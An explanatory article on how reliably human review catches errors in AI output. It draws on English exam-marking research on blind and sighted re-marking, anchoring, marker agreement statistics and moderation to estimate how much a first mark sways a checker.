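# Does human review of AI outputs catch errors? Evidence from exam marking and moderation

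## How examinations check their marks, and how that resembles signing off AI output

In human review of AI output, a person looks over what an AI system has produced, such as a letter, a block of code or a decision on a claim, and approves it before it takes effect. This approval is usually called sign-off. How good a safeguard it is depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice and change the AI's work when it is wrong. An organisation can rarely tell this from its own records, because a log of approvals does not show which approved outputs were wrong.

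Public examinations have had a version of this problem for decades. One person marks a student's answer, a second person checks the mark, and someone must decide whether the second opinion should replace the first. Exam boards also measure how well their checks work, and in England the regulator publishes much of what they find.

### The path of a script

Most students in England take GCSE exams at about 16, and many go on to A levels at about 18, with some also taking the smaller AS qualification. Four exam boards (AQA, Cambridge OCR, Pearson and WJEC) set and mark the papers, and a public body, Ofqual, regulates the boards. In its annual delivery report, Ofqual (2025) counted more than 17 million scripts from over 1.3 million students in that summer's exams. Examiners marked them under around 73,000 contracts, and the boards issued about 6.5 million results in August.

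Most marking now happens on screen. An exam board may send an examiner a whole script, or it may split the script into questions, so that many examiners mark each student's work. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), most examiners are current or former teachers, they have ten years of examining experience on average, and they see neither the student's name nor the school's. Before starting, each examiner must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard.

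The boards keep checking once marking is under way. For on-screen marking, most add to each examiner's queue some answers that senior examiners have already marked. Some also have two examiners mark the same answer independently. *Quality of marking* (2021), Ofqual's guide for boards submitting data, defines another method, backreading, as a supervisor marking answers that an examiner has already marked and comparing the two marks. Examiners who mark on paper send samples of their marking to a more senior colleague. If a paper-based examiner's marking is off the standard but consistent, the board can adjust the marks. If the marking is inconsistent, the board stops the examiner and reviews all of that person's marking.

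Teachers often mark coursework themselves. The exam board then checks a sample from each school and adjusts the school's marks if they are too low or too high. Examiners call this moderation.

After results day, a school can ask for a review. Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025) describes three services: a clerical check that someone marked every question and added up the marks correctly, a review of the marking itself, and a review of the moderation. Students cannot normally apply on their own, and the exam board charges a fee if the grade stays the same. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools requested reviews for 2.9% of some 17.5 million component entries in summer 2025. A component is one exam paper or one piece of coursework. Of all grades, schools challenged 4.6% and the boards changed 1.1%.

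### One essay and the terms it needs

Suppose an examiner gives a student's essay paper 22 marks out of 40. That 22 is the first mark, which is the judgement to be checked, whether it comes from an examiner or an AI. The person who reviews it is the checker, whose job title might be second marker, senior examiner, reviewer or moderator.

Senior examiners have agreed that the essay deserves 30. This mark is the standard for other markers, and exam boards call it the "definitive" mark, according to *Marking consistency metrics an update*. It differs slightly from the essay's true score, which is the average mark the essay would get from very many independent markings and might be 29.3. Nobody can observe a true score directly, but the goal of marking, according to *Review of quality of marking in exams* (2013), is for candidates to get marks as close as possible to their "true" scores, whoever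 does the marking.

Two careful examiners will often differ by a mark or two, so boards set a tolerance, which is the largest difference they accept without acting. If an essay's correct mark is 30 and the tolerance is 3, the board accepts any mark from 27 to 33, and 22 is wrong. An essay that the board adds to a marker's queue unannounced, to test the marker, is called a seed item.

A checker who reads a clean copy of the essay is checking blind. A checker who can see the 22 and the examiner's annotations is doing sighted checking. Imagine that the same checker would have given 30 blind but settles on 26 after seeing the 22. She began 8 marks away from the first mark and ended 4 away, so half of her disagreement survived. That fraction is the retained share:

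retained share = (sighted mark − first mark) ÷ (blind mark − first mark)

A retained share of 1 means that seeing the first mark made no difference to her, and 0 means that she copied it. At 0.5, she gives 26, which is more than 3 marks from the first mark of 22, so she flags the discrepancy. At 0.25, she would give 24, which is within tolerance, and the wrong mark would stand.

Severity and drift describe a marker's behaviour over many scripts. Severity is how strict a marker is compared with others, so an examiner who typically gives 2 marks fewer than colleagues for the same essays is severe by 2 marks. Drift is a change in severity over time, such as from 1 mark in the first week to 3 in the third. Moderation also works on a batch of scripts. A moderator might check ten of a school's sixty essays and find their marks 4 too high, and the board would then lower the marks of all sixty.

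The two most important figures for a checker are the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of 100 marked essays have wrong marks. A checker who queries 6 of those 10 has a catch rate of 60%, and if she also queries 9 of the 90 correct marks, her false alarm rate is 10%. The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a checker who queried everything would catch every error. At the other extreme is rubber-stamping, which is approval the checker would have given whatever the output said. Someone who approves the 22 but would also have approved a 12 or a 35 is rubber-stamping, though on paper this looks the same as careful approval of a correct mark.

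### Four steps, each of which can fail

A check corrects an error only if someone selects the piece of work and the checker reads it properly, notices the error and overrules the first mark. The chance of a correction is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. Even if each step is quite reliable, the overall check can be mediocre. With a 90% chance of success at each of the four steps, the check corrects about 66% of errors. If a person looks at every AI output, selection is certain, and a 90% chance at each of the other three steps raises this to about 73%.

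Review on request misses errors mainly because of which marks get challenged, though it is hard to estimate how many it misses this way. Reviewers probably see more than 2.9% of the errors, because schools can look at marked GCSE scripts before deciding whether to ask for a review, and presumably ask more often where something looks wrong. Schools also ask when a lot is at stake. The GCSE grade they challenged most often in 2025 was grade 3, just below the grade 4 that matters for further study and many jobs. Students whose marks were too generous have no reason to complain, and boards raised 24.1% of challenged GCSE grades but lowered fewer than 0.1%. An organisation that checks an AI's decisions only when somebody objects should likewise expect to hear from applicants who were wrongly refused but not from those wrongly approved.

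Trained examiners can misread a short answer even with a mark scheme at hand. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues asked experienced examiners in biology and English language to mark and review scripts that had already been through a review in 2016, and then to discuss the answers on which their marks diverged. In biology, 23 of the 64 answers discussed had apparently caused lapses of attention, mostly through word spotting, where the examiner looks for a term from the mark scheme and misses the sentence around it. One answer got the mark for saying that the blood "vasoconstricts", which contains the keyword, although it is the blood vessels that constrict. In English, only 2 of 56 answers had caused such lapses, although examiners described other shortcuts ("I see football, I see band 4, straightaway"). Some markers had also broken procedure, for instance by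 choosing the right band for an answer and then taking the mark from another question's scheme. The researchers picked these answers because they were hard to mark, so the proportions cannot be generalised to ordinary scripts.

A checker may be more exposed to this than the first marker. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, cites work by Graydon and Lehman indicating that people may check a task less well than they would do it. The danger is greatest when most of the material is correct and the process lets the checker skip the thinking that the original task required. Much the same conditions apply when a person approves the output of a good AI system.

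A checker can notice an error only if there is one and her own view differs from the one on the page. Often there is no error. In the study by Morin and colleagues, examiners were unsure what the student meant in 51 of the 64 biology answers. One student wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects", and some examiners accepted it while others did not. In English, the more common problem, found in 48 of 56 answers, was that the mark scheme was too imprecise to settle what counted as quality. (An answer could fall into more than one category.) In such cases more than one mark is legitimate, so a checker who disagrees has not necessarily found an error.

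Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* therefore limits when a reviewer can change a mark. It covers A levels, and its approach also applies to GCSE reviews. The reviewer first looks for clerical errors, such as an unmarked answer. If a question's marks can only be right or wrong, the reviewer corrects a wrong one. If marking the question takes academic judgement, the reviewer corrects any error that involved no judgement, and otherwise changes the mark only if the examiner's judgement was unreasonable. A reviewer who would have given our essay 24 must leave the 22 alone if 22 was also a reasonable mark. Ofqual argues that replacing one reasonable mark with another, often higher, would unfairly favour students who ask for a review over those who don't.

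In summer 2025, reviews left 62.7% of the GCSE component marks they covered unchanged, and 55.7% at AS and A level. Those unchanged marks are a mixture of correct marks, errors that the reviewer missed, and marks that the reviewer disagreed with but was told not to change, so the figures can't be used to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch.

The table sets each step beside its counterpart in AI sign-off.

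| Step | In examinations | In AI sign-off | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone selects the work | A school requests a review, or a board draws a sample | A person receives every output, a sample, or only flagged cases | The wrong output never reaches a checker |
| The checker reads it properly | The examiner reads the whole answer against the mark scheme | The reviewer reads the output and the material behind it | Skimming, word spotting, missed pages |
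| The checker notices the error | Her own judgement falls outside the tolerance | The reviewer sees a conflict with the facts or the rules | The first answer looks plausible and draws her judgement towards it |
| The checker overrules | The reviewer finds a marking error and changes the mark | The reviewer edits or rejects the output | Rules, workload or self-doubt favour leaving it alone |

The exam regulator, Ofqual, has itself drawn the parallel between checking examiners' marks and checking an AI's. Its rules do not allow an AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, but Williamson considers several ways of combining an AI marker with people, and most resemble existing checks on examiners' marks. If the AI marks everything and a person checks a sample, the arrangement is close to moderation. If a person reviews every AI mark, it is sighted checking. Williamson expects no efficiency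 gain from this, and warns that people may review uncritically or be anchored, meaning that seeing the AI's mark pulls their own estimate towards it. If the AI and a person mark in parallel, with a further review where they disagree, it is blind double marking, which avoids the anchoring.

She also takes up the legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai's point that if a person approves the AI's decision without challenging it, the AI is still the decision-maker. Ofqual already applies much the same principle between people. When the person deciding a review or appeal asks a senior examiner for a report and accepts it uncritically, Ofqual treats that as handing the decision to the senior examiner.

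### Why examinations make good evidence

Any number of people can mark the same exam script without knowing what marks the others gave, which is not true of most office work. Each mark can therefore be checked against independent ones. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) draws on live monitoring data from all four exam boards in eleven subjects. The data included about 11.8 million seed items, each pairing an examiner's mark with a definitive mark that the examiner had not seen, and another 600,000 answers that two examiners had marked independently. Few employers could produce even a few hundred such pairs for the AI outputs their staff approve.

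Researchers can also vary what the checker sees. Morin and colleagues split each group of examiners in half. One half marked clean copies of one batch of 50 scripts and reviewed a second batch with the original marks and annotations showing, while the other half did the reverse. This design lets researchers compare judgements of the same essays made with and without the original marks in view, which is impossible with an ordinary approval log.

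However, the standard is itself a human judgement. One or more senior examiners usually set the definitive mark, the boards keep no formal record of who took part in each case, and Rhead and colleagues had to assume that the process introduced no bias. A marker who disagrees with the definitive mark is occasionally right. Exam data also cannot show whether people check a machine's work as they check a colleague's. Still, an imperfect standard can be used to count the errors a checker misses, as long as she cannot see it.

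## How closely independent markers agree

A checker who works blind compares the first mark with her own, but her own marking varies. She might give an essay worth 30 a 28 on one day and a 32 on another. A gap between the two marks may therefore come from an error in the first mark or from her own variation. The less consistent she is, the weaker a small gap is as evidence that the first mark was wrong.

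Suppose she is right on average and flags any first mark that differs from her own by more than the tolerance. The table shows how often she would flag three different first marks for the essay if her marks follow a bell curve centred on 30. Scatter here means the standard deviation, and about two thirds of her marks fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| First mark | Scatter 1 mark, tolerance 3 | Scatter 3 marks, tolerance 3 | Scatter 3 marks, tolerance 6 |
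|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (correct) | 0.3% | 32% | 5% |
| 26 | 84% | 64% | 25% |
| 22 | almost 100% | 95% | 75% |

With a scatter of 1 mark, she hardly ever flags a correct mark and catches most 4-mark errors. With a scatter of 3, she flags a third of correct marks and is only twice as likely to flag a 4-mark error as a correct mark. Doubling the tolerance removes most of these false alarms, but she then misses three quarters of the 4-mark errors. She still catches most 8-mark errors, so inconsistency matters most when errors are small.

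### How far apart real markers are

In real exams, examiners' marks differ much more in some subjects than in others. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues asked up to eight examiners on each of 23 papers to mark the same 100 scripts, then compared their totals with those of the principal examiner, who sets the standard for the paper. The standard deviation of the differences was about 2% of the available marks in GCSE mathematics, 4% in GCSE biology, 6% to 12% in GCSE English language, and 10% to 16% in AS history and English literature. On a 40-mark paper, that is a range from less than 1 mark to about 6. Team leaders, who supervise other examiners, were only slightly closer to the principal examiner than ordinary examiners were, differing by 6.6% on average compared with 7.4%.

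In 2018, Rhead and colleagues updated their consistency metrics with the exam boards' monitoring data, using 16.4 million marks from summer 2017. Nearly all of these marks were for seed items, which typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work.

Examiners agree very closely on short questions with an objectively correct answer. In the 2016 version of the metrics, Rhead and colleagues list about 2.2 million marks that examiners gave to physics seed items in 2015, of which 94.7% matched the definitive mark exactly and 99.4% came within one mark. Most physics questions are worth six marks or fewer. Across all subjects, exact agreement fell steeply as the maximum mark for a question rose, while the scatter of marks grew roughly in proportion to the maximum. In studies from other countries, exact agreement on six-mark questions ranged from 46% to 75%. Agreement in the seven subjects that Rhead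 and colleagues compared with these studies was broadly within that range, with geography near the bottom, and hardly changed between 2013 and 2017.

Students care mostly about the grade, so the metrics also include the probability of receiving the definitive grade, meaning the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. Rhead and colleagues took the average marking difference on each question and its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and added each of them up over the whole paper:

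scatter of the total = √(variance on question 1 + variance on question 2 + …)

This assumes that the differences on separate questions are independent, which is reasonable if different examiners mark them. For each possible total, they then calculated how much of a bell curve with that average and scatter falls within the same grade, and averaged the results over the marks candidates got. If a grade is 10 marks wide and the scatter is 3 marks, a student in the middle of the grade has about a 90% chance of getting it, compared with about 50% for a student on the boundary.

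For whole qualifications, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. The probability of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 in every qualification, but a student who deserves a 4 and gets a 3 counts as within one grade.

Marking looks more reliable for whole qualifications than for single papers because errors partly cancel. If a student takes three 80-mark papers, each with a scatter of 3 marks, the scatter of the total is 5.2 marks rather than 9, so it falls from 3.8% to 2.2% of the marks available. On single papers, the average probability of receiving the definitive grade was about 0.81 in physics and 0.52 in English language. Some of that difference may come from grade widths rather than marking, since the same marking error is more likely to change the grade where boundaries are close together.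 Errors do not cancel for someone who signs off one AI output at a time, so the figures for single questions are the closer comparison.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose five essays have definitive marks of 14, 20, 25, 30 and 36. Marker A gives them 10, 16, 21, 26 and 32, each 4 marks too low. Marker B gives them 15, 19, 25, 31 and 35.

| Measure | What it records | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|---|
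| Correlation | Whether the two sets of marks rise and fall together (1 = perfectly) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Exact agreement | The share of marks that are identical | 0% | 20% |
| Mean absolute difference | The average gap, ignoring its direction | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean difference | Severity | −4.0 | 0 |

Marker A has a slightly higher correlation than marker B, but with a tolerance of 3, all of A's marks are wrong and none of B's are. Correlation cannot reveal a constant difference in severity, because it stays the same when every mark is raised or lowered by the same amount.

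In Holmes and colleagues' study of GCSE English literature, examiners at two boards marked higher than their principal examiner by about 7% of the available marks, and those at a third board marked lower by about 6%. The study took place some eight months after the exam, so it may have been the principal examiners whose standards had shifted. Severity can matter more than scatter. Of the 18 physics qualifications that Rhead and colleagues analysed in 2016, the one with the lowest probability of the definitive grade, 0.85, had a fairly small scatter of 1.5%, but its examiners were the most severe, at 1.4% below the definitive mark.

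Correlation also depends on how varied the work is. Dhawan and Bramley (2013), in *Estimation of inter-rater reliability*, compared exam papers made up of short questions with similar papers that included long ones. In one pair, each worth 60 marks, markers' totals correlated with the definitive marks at 0.98 on the short-question paper and 0.97 on the paper with long questions. Yet 83% of totals on the short-question paper were within one mark of the definitive total, against 37% on the other. The seed scripts for the paper with long questions differed much more in quality, with a standard deviation of 11 marks against 7, so the markers' disagreements were small relative to the differences between scripts.

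The two Ofqual projects had 15 papers in common. Across these, the scatter that Holmes and colleagues measured had a correlation of 0.94 with the scatter in the seed data. They took this as a sign that both methods are valid. It does support using either method to rank papers, but their own scatter was 36% larger on average. One likely reason is that boards seldom choose very ambiguous answers as seed items, which would make marking look more consistent in the seed data than it is. Another is that examiners may have taken less care in a study with no consequences for students.

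Sign-off usually ends in a yes or no, and there the plain percentage of agreement flatters people who nearly always say yes. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 100 AI outputs and each approves 90. Both approve 83 and both reject 3, so they agree on 86. If each had instead picked ten to reject at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The statistic called kappa corrects for this:

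kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers agreed on 86% of outputs, and 82% agreement would be expected by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. One reviewer approved seven of the ten outputs that the other rejected, which a manager might overlook if 86% agreement seemed good enough.

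### What a second independent mark adds

If one marker is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to get a second mark and average the two. In the standard theory, each mark is the true score plus that marker's own error. Averaging leaves the true score alone, while the errors partly cancel if they are independent. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k markers, where r is the correlation between two single markers:

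reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Correlation between single markers | Two markers | Three markers | Four markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

*Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes a 1966 study by Head in which four experienced biology teachers each marked the same 290 scripts from a new exam for 16-year-olds that included an essay. The average correlation between single teachers' marks was 0.64. When Head averaged the teachers' marks in pairs, the average correlation rose to 0.84.

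Head's figure of 0.84 is higher than the 0.78 that the formula predicts. Overlap between the pairs may explain the difference. Four teachers allow only three comparisons between pairs with no teacher in common, and pairs that share a teacher also share that teacher's errors. If Head included comparisons between overlapping pairs, 0.84 overstates the gain, though a rise to 0.78 would still be substantial.

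In a study published in 1971, Lucas tested the method under real exam conditions in South Australia, where six examiners marked the same 44 biology essays from 0 to 6. All six agreed on only one essay. Twelve essays got a 0 from one examiner and a 3 from another, although 0 was meant for missing or completely irrelevant answers. Lucas also found that adding a second mark improved reliability the most, while a third and fourth brought smaller improvements, as the formula implies.

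Cox did not accept that this made marks better, and called it "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied that this would be true only if each marker was very consistent but the markers agreed poorly with one another. When markers agree fairly well, their average expresses the team's shared view and becomes more reliable as the team grows. However, averaging can't remove an error that the markers share. If a whole team is 7% too lenient, so is its average. Similarly, two reviewers who rely on the same faulty customer record will both approve the same wrong letter.

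More recent studies have found much smaller gains. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) reports Black's analysis of 512,224 marks that examiners gave to seed scripts during live marking in six subjects, including English, geography and psychology. A second mark improved reliability only slightly, and would barely have increased the number of students who got their true grade. In Fearnley's 2005 study of GCSE English and AS business studies, pairing examiners at random brought marks significantly closer to the senior examiner's for at most a quarter of the examiners, and made agreement worse for one.

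Ofqual suggests that the change may reflect how exams have changed since the 1980s. That could matter because, by the formula, a second marker adds 0.14 to a reliability of 0.64 but only 0.05 to one of 0.90. The studies also measured different things. Head and Lucas used essay answers, whereas Black analysed individual questions of many types, and markers disagree little on short factual questions, so averaging their marks has little effect. Head also measured how well markers agreed with each other, while Fearnley measured how close their marks came to a senior examiner's. If two examiners both read the mark scheme differently from the senior examiner, averaging their marks will not bring them closer to the senior examiner's mark. It is hard to say how much each explanation contributes.

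Averaging two markers' marks can still improve reliability in essay subjects. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, describe the benefit in recent studies as quite small by historical standards, but possibly greater for certain subjects and questions. If the markers' errors are independent, averaging two marks cuts the scatter by 29%. On the two 90-mark papers that Dhawan and Bramley studied, that would reduce it from 7.4 marks to 5.3 for the paper with long questions, but only from 2.0 to 1.4 for the one with short questions. All such gains depend on the second marker not having seen the first mark.

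### Errors and legitimate differences

Morin and colleagues used 120 hard-to-mark answers to test a classification by Black and Newton, which divides the causes of disagreement into two kinds of error and two kinds of uncertainty. All the answers fitted the classification, many of them in more than one category.

| Cause | What happens | Example | Biology (of 64) | English (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
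| Procedural error | The marker breaks the rules | Giving 3 marks where the mark scheme allows 0 or 1 | 21 | 15 |
| Attentional error | The marker misses or misreads something | Overlooking a point in a densely written answer | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | It is unclear what the student meant | A handwritten F that could be a capital or a small letter, in a genetics question where the difference matters | 51 | 35 |
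| Definitional uncertainty | The mark scheme does not settle what the answer is worth | Two correct features of fungal cells followed by two wrong ones | 15 | 48 |

A careful second look can correct a procedural or attentional error. It helps much less with the two kinds of uncertainty, because the information needed to resolve them is not on the page. In the fungi example, some examiners ignored the wrong features and others took a mark off, and the mark scheme supported neither approach. If the scheme had included an instruction to ignore wrong extra features, taking a mark off would have been a procedural error, which a checker can correct. Some disagreements that seem to be the checkers' fault therefore come from gaps in the instructions.

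Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, suggested using the word "accuracy" for objective exam questions and "agreement" for longer answers. A similar distinction often applies within a single AI output. In a refund letter, the amount and the date are either right or wrong, while the tone and the fullness of the explanation are matters of judgement.

Checking the refund amount is like marking physics. Nearly all competent reviewers who look it up should get the same figure, so if one of them disagrees with the AI, there is probably an error somewhere, and the main risk is that nobody checks. Judging the explanation is more like marking English. A reviewer can still recognise a very bad one, but a mild objection may reflect her own preferences as much as the quality of the letter. An organisation that counts every edit to an explanation as an AI error will therefore overestimate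 the error rate.

An expert can only partly settle disagreements between markers. On two of the essay scripts that Dhawan and Bramley examined, most markers broadly agreed with each other but not with the definitive mark, which may have been wrong. Agreement in a meeting also differs from independent agreement. When Morin and colleagues brought examiners together, biology examiners argued openly with the principal examiner, but English examiners were often reluctant to admit that they had given a very different mark.

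Unreliable reviewers also limit how good an AI can appear. Under the theory behind the Spearman-Brown formula, the correlation between true scores and one marker's marks is the square root of that marker's reliability. If an AI had given every script in Head's study its true score, its marks would have had a correlation of only 0.8 with a typical teacher's, and anyone who took that teacher's marks as the standard would have counted the teacher's errors as the AI's.

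## What happens when the second marker sees the first mark

A second mark is most informative when the second marker works without seeing the first mark or annotations, but exam boards often show them to her. According to Meadows and Billington's *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (2005), senior examiners who monitor their teams re-mark samples of scripts with the first marks and annotations in front of them. Markers who carry out post-results reviews see them too. In nearly all sign-off of AI output, the reviewer likewise reads what the AI wrote before forming her own view.

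### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a person's own estimate. In a well-known 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a supposedly random number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the number 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65.

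One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value they find plausible, so they tend to stop too soon. Another is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested 1,968 people, and its results fitted the first explanation better. Anchoring was stronger when people were under mental load and weaker when the anchor told them less about the answer. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected, but incentives made little difference.

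It isn't obvious from this how strongly the first mark should affect an examiner. Her knowledge of the subject should protect her, but the mark comes from a trained colleague who has read the same script, so she has far more reason to take it seriously than she would a random number.

### Re-marking with and without the first mark

In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts from O levels, the exams that preceded GCSEs. Murphy removed the original examiners' marks and comments from half the scripts and left them on the other half. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) gives the results. When the original marks had been removed, the new marks differed from them by 5.51 marks on average, and the correlation between the two was 0.87. When the original marks were visible,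 the average difference was 2.74 marks and the correlation was 0.94.

Murphy acknowledged that the clean and annotated scripts were different scripts. If the clean ones happened to be harder to mark, examiners would have disagreed more about them anyway.

A 2007 experiment by Vidal Rodeiro, which Ofqual also discusses, largely removes this doubt. She used 200 scripts from a GCSE English paper worth 40 marks and 200 from a Classical Greek literature paper worth 60. In each subject, two assistant examiners each re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments removed. Two senior or experienced examiners each re-marked 100 scripts without the original marks and comments and another 100 with them. Every script was therefore re-marked twice blind and once with the original marks and comments visible.

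| Comparison with the original mark | Assistant examiners, blind | Senior examiners, blind | Senior examiners, sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: average difference | 4.49 marks | 5.64 marks | 1.84 marks |
| English: identical marks | 8% | 3% | 36% |
| English: more than 10% of the available marks apart | 38% | 51.5% | 11.5% |
| Greek: average difference | 2.16 marks | 1.97 marks | 0.67 marks |
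| Greek: identical marks | 16% | 17% | 50% |
| Greek: more than 10% of the available marks apart | 5.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Seeing the first mark made serious disagreements much less common. In English, the senior examiners differed from the original mark by more than 4 marks on 103 of the 200 scripts when they marked blind, but on only 23 when they could see it. In the experiment, a disagreement that large sent the script to the principal examiner for a final decision, so showing the first mark kept most of those 103 scripts from being referred.

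Examiners marked about five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the original marks, although some had expected the annotated scripts to be quicker. So there is no sign that they agreed more with the original marks when they could see them because they had stopped reading. A manager who tracked only the time reviewers spent on each item would therefore probably not notice anchoring.

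The examiners' overall standard also moved towards that of the original marks. The original English marks averaged 22.1. The senior examiners were more generous when they marked blind, averaging 25.3, but they averaged only 22.7 when they could see the original marks.

### How much of the disagreement survives

These results can be turned into an estimate of the retained share. If a checker keeps the same fraction of every disagreement, her average sighted difference is that fraction of her average blind difference, so

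retained share = average sighted difference ÷ average blind difference

The formula requires only the averages from two comparable sets of marks. This is useful because a marker cannot mark the same script for the first time twice, once blind and once with the original mark in view.

| Experiment | Average blind difference | Average sighted difference | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, O level | 5.51 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
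| Vidal Rodeiro, English | 5.64 | 1.84 | 0.33 |
| Vidal Rodeiro, Greek | 1.97 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The scripts in the two conditions must be similar, which is less certain for Murphy's study than for Vidal Rodeiro's. The checkers must be similar too. Comparing the sighted senior examiners in English with the blind assistants would give a retained share of 0.41, but part of that figure would reflect differences between the two groups. Finally, the checkers' underlying severity must be the same in both conditions. If an examiner was more generous when marking the clean scripts, the blind differences would be larger and the retained share would look smaller than it was.

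The average marks in English give a lower figure. The senior examiners were 3.23 marks more generous than the original examiners when they could not see the first mark and 0.65 marks more generous when they could, so only about a fifth of the difference in severity remained. I would not put much weight on the exact number, which comes from two examiners, but it suggests that a first mark can influence a checker's general standard at least as strongly as her view of a particular script.

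The retained share is also an average, and the examiners behaved quite differently from script to script. If the senior examiners had kept exactly a third of every disagreement in English, about 15% of their sighted marks would have matched the original after rounding to whole marks, and about 5% would have differed from it by more than 4 marks. The actual figures were 36% and 11.5%. It seems that the examiners often left the original mark unchanged, but sometimes kept much more than a third of a large disagreement. Assuming a constant retained share would therefore somewhat understate how well the check found large discrepancies in this experiment.

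The retained share also determines how large an error can slip through a tolerance. For a sighted checker to flag a mark, her blind disagreement must exceed

tolerance ÷ retained share

With a tolerance of 3 marks, that threshold is 6 marks if she keeps half of her disagreement and 9 if she keeps a third. A threshold of 9 is enough to hide the 8-mark error in the essay marked 22.

According to Ofqual, people often complain that reviews of marking are a form of rubber-stamping. Complete rubber-stamping would mean a retained share of 0, and the examiners in these experiments were above that. But an error of a few marks may still go uncorrected, as it would with rubber-stamping.

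### What this does to double marking and monitoring

A second mark adds less to an average when the second examiner has seen the first. Suppose the first examiner gives an essay 22 and the second would give it 30 blind, for an average of 26. If the second examiner sees the 22 and keeps only a third of her disagreement, she gives about 24.7 and the average falls to about 23.3. The first examiner's opinion then has five-sixths of the weight in the average instead of half.

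Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, tested this by having two groups of examiners mark the same 100 scripts in each of two subjects. In one group, the second examiner in each pair could see the first's marks and comments, while everyone in the other group worked from clean copies. Fearnley compared their marks with those of a senior examiner who had also worked from clean copies. For pairs matched on past performance, averaging two blind marks in English reduced the typical gap to the senior examiner's mark from 3.9 marks to 3.3, on a paper worth 54. When the first marks were visible, averaging reduced it from 3.8 to 3.4. In business studies, averaging blind marks reduced the gap from 5.2 marks to 4.5, but averaging left it at 6.3 when the first marks were visible.

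The two groups had different examiners, so some of this may be due to chance. But the marks within the sighted pairs were also unusually similar. In English, four of the eight sighted pairs had correlations above 0.92, while correlations between examiners in that group were typically between 0.65 and 0.83.

Seniority did not seem to protect examiners much either. Fearnley had one senior examiner in English mark scripts that already carried the marks of two assistants. His marks correlated with theirs at 0.92 and 0.96. Another senior examiner, who marked without seeing the assistants' marks, had correlations of only 0.71 and 0.84 with the same two assistants. The average mark of the examiner who had seen their marks was also closer to the assistants' averages.

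Anchoring matters more in monitoring, because the supervisor is trying to find out how good an examiner is. The exam board AQA used to ask each new marking team for ten scripts per examiner at the start. Five were photocopies that senior examiners had already marked. The other five came from the examiner's own pile and were re-marked by a senior examiner who could see the examiner's marks. Meadows (2006) compared the two kinds of script in *The Use of 'Live' versus Photocopied Scripts in the First Phase Sample*, using records for more than 500 examiners from summer 2002.

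The differences between examiner and senior examiner were about 31% larger on the photocopies in science and mathematics units, and 37% larger in arts units. In history they were 80% larger, but in English literature there was no overall difference between the two kinds of script. It would be wrong to calculate a retained share from these figures, because the two kinds of script differed in other ways. For example, examiners chose their own five scripts and were supposed to include any that they found problematic. This could have increased the differences on the sighted scripts, and may partly explain the odd result in English literature.

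*Exploring Second Phase Samples* (Billington, 2009), a later AQA study, looked at twelve examiners marking an A-level physical education paper. Each examiner submitted a sample of their own marking, and a supervisor re-marked it with the original marks visible. The examiners also marked two sets of clean scripts for which the principal examiner had already set the marks. On their own scripts, their marks differed from the supervisor's by an average of 3.1% of the largest possible difference. On the two clean sets, they differed from the principal examiner's by 7.0% and 8.2%.

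Billington then had the principal examiner re-mark a quarter of the scripts that five of these examiners had marked for the real exam, this time without seeing their marks. The five examiners' marks differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 8.9%, compared with 3.3% in the sighted sample. For one examiner, the difference was 2.4% in the sighted sample and 12.1% in the blind re-marking.

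The ratios in this study are around 0.4, close to the retained shares in the experiments, but several things besides anchoring could have contributed. Examiners picked their own scripts for the sighted sample and knew that the board would judge them on it. A supervisor re-marked that sample, while the principal examiner set the standard for the others. Billington also chose the five examiners because their results had varied a lot between samples. Still, a board that looked only at the sighted sample would have thought much better of these examiners than the blind re-marking supports.

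This can affect students' results, because exam boards use such samples to decide whether to adjust all of an examiner's marks. Suppose an examiner marks 4 marks too severely and the supervisor, influenced by the first mark, corrects only a third of the difference. The examiner will appear to be 1.3 marks too severe, and adding 1.3 marks to every script will leave most of the error in place. Meadows and Billington describe an earlier study in which Murphy found that adjustments were usually in the right direction but too small. He suggested that the adjustments were inappropriate or that the examiners were too erratic for any single adjustment to work. Supervisors influenced by the first mark would produce the same pattern, though his study does not show that they were the cause.

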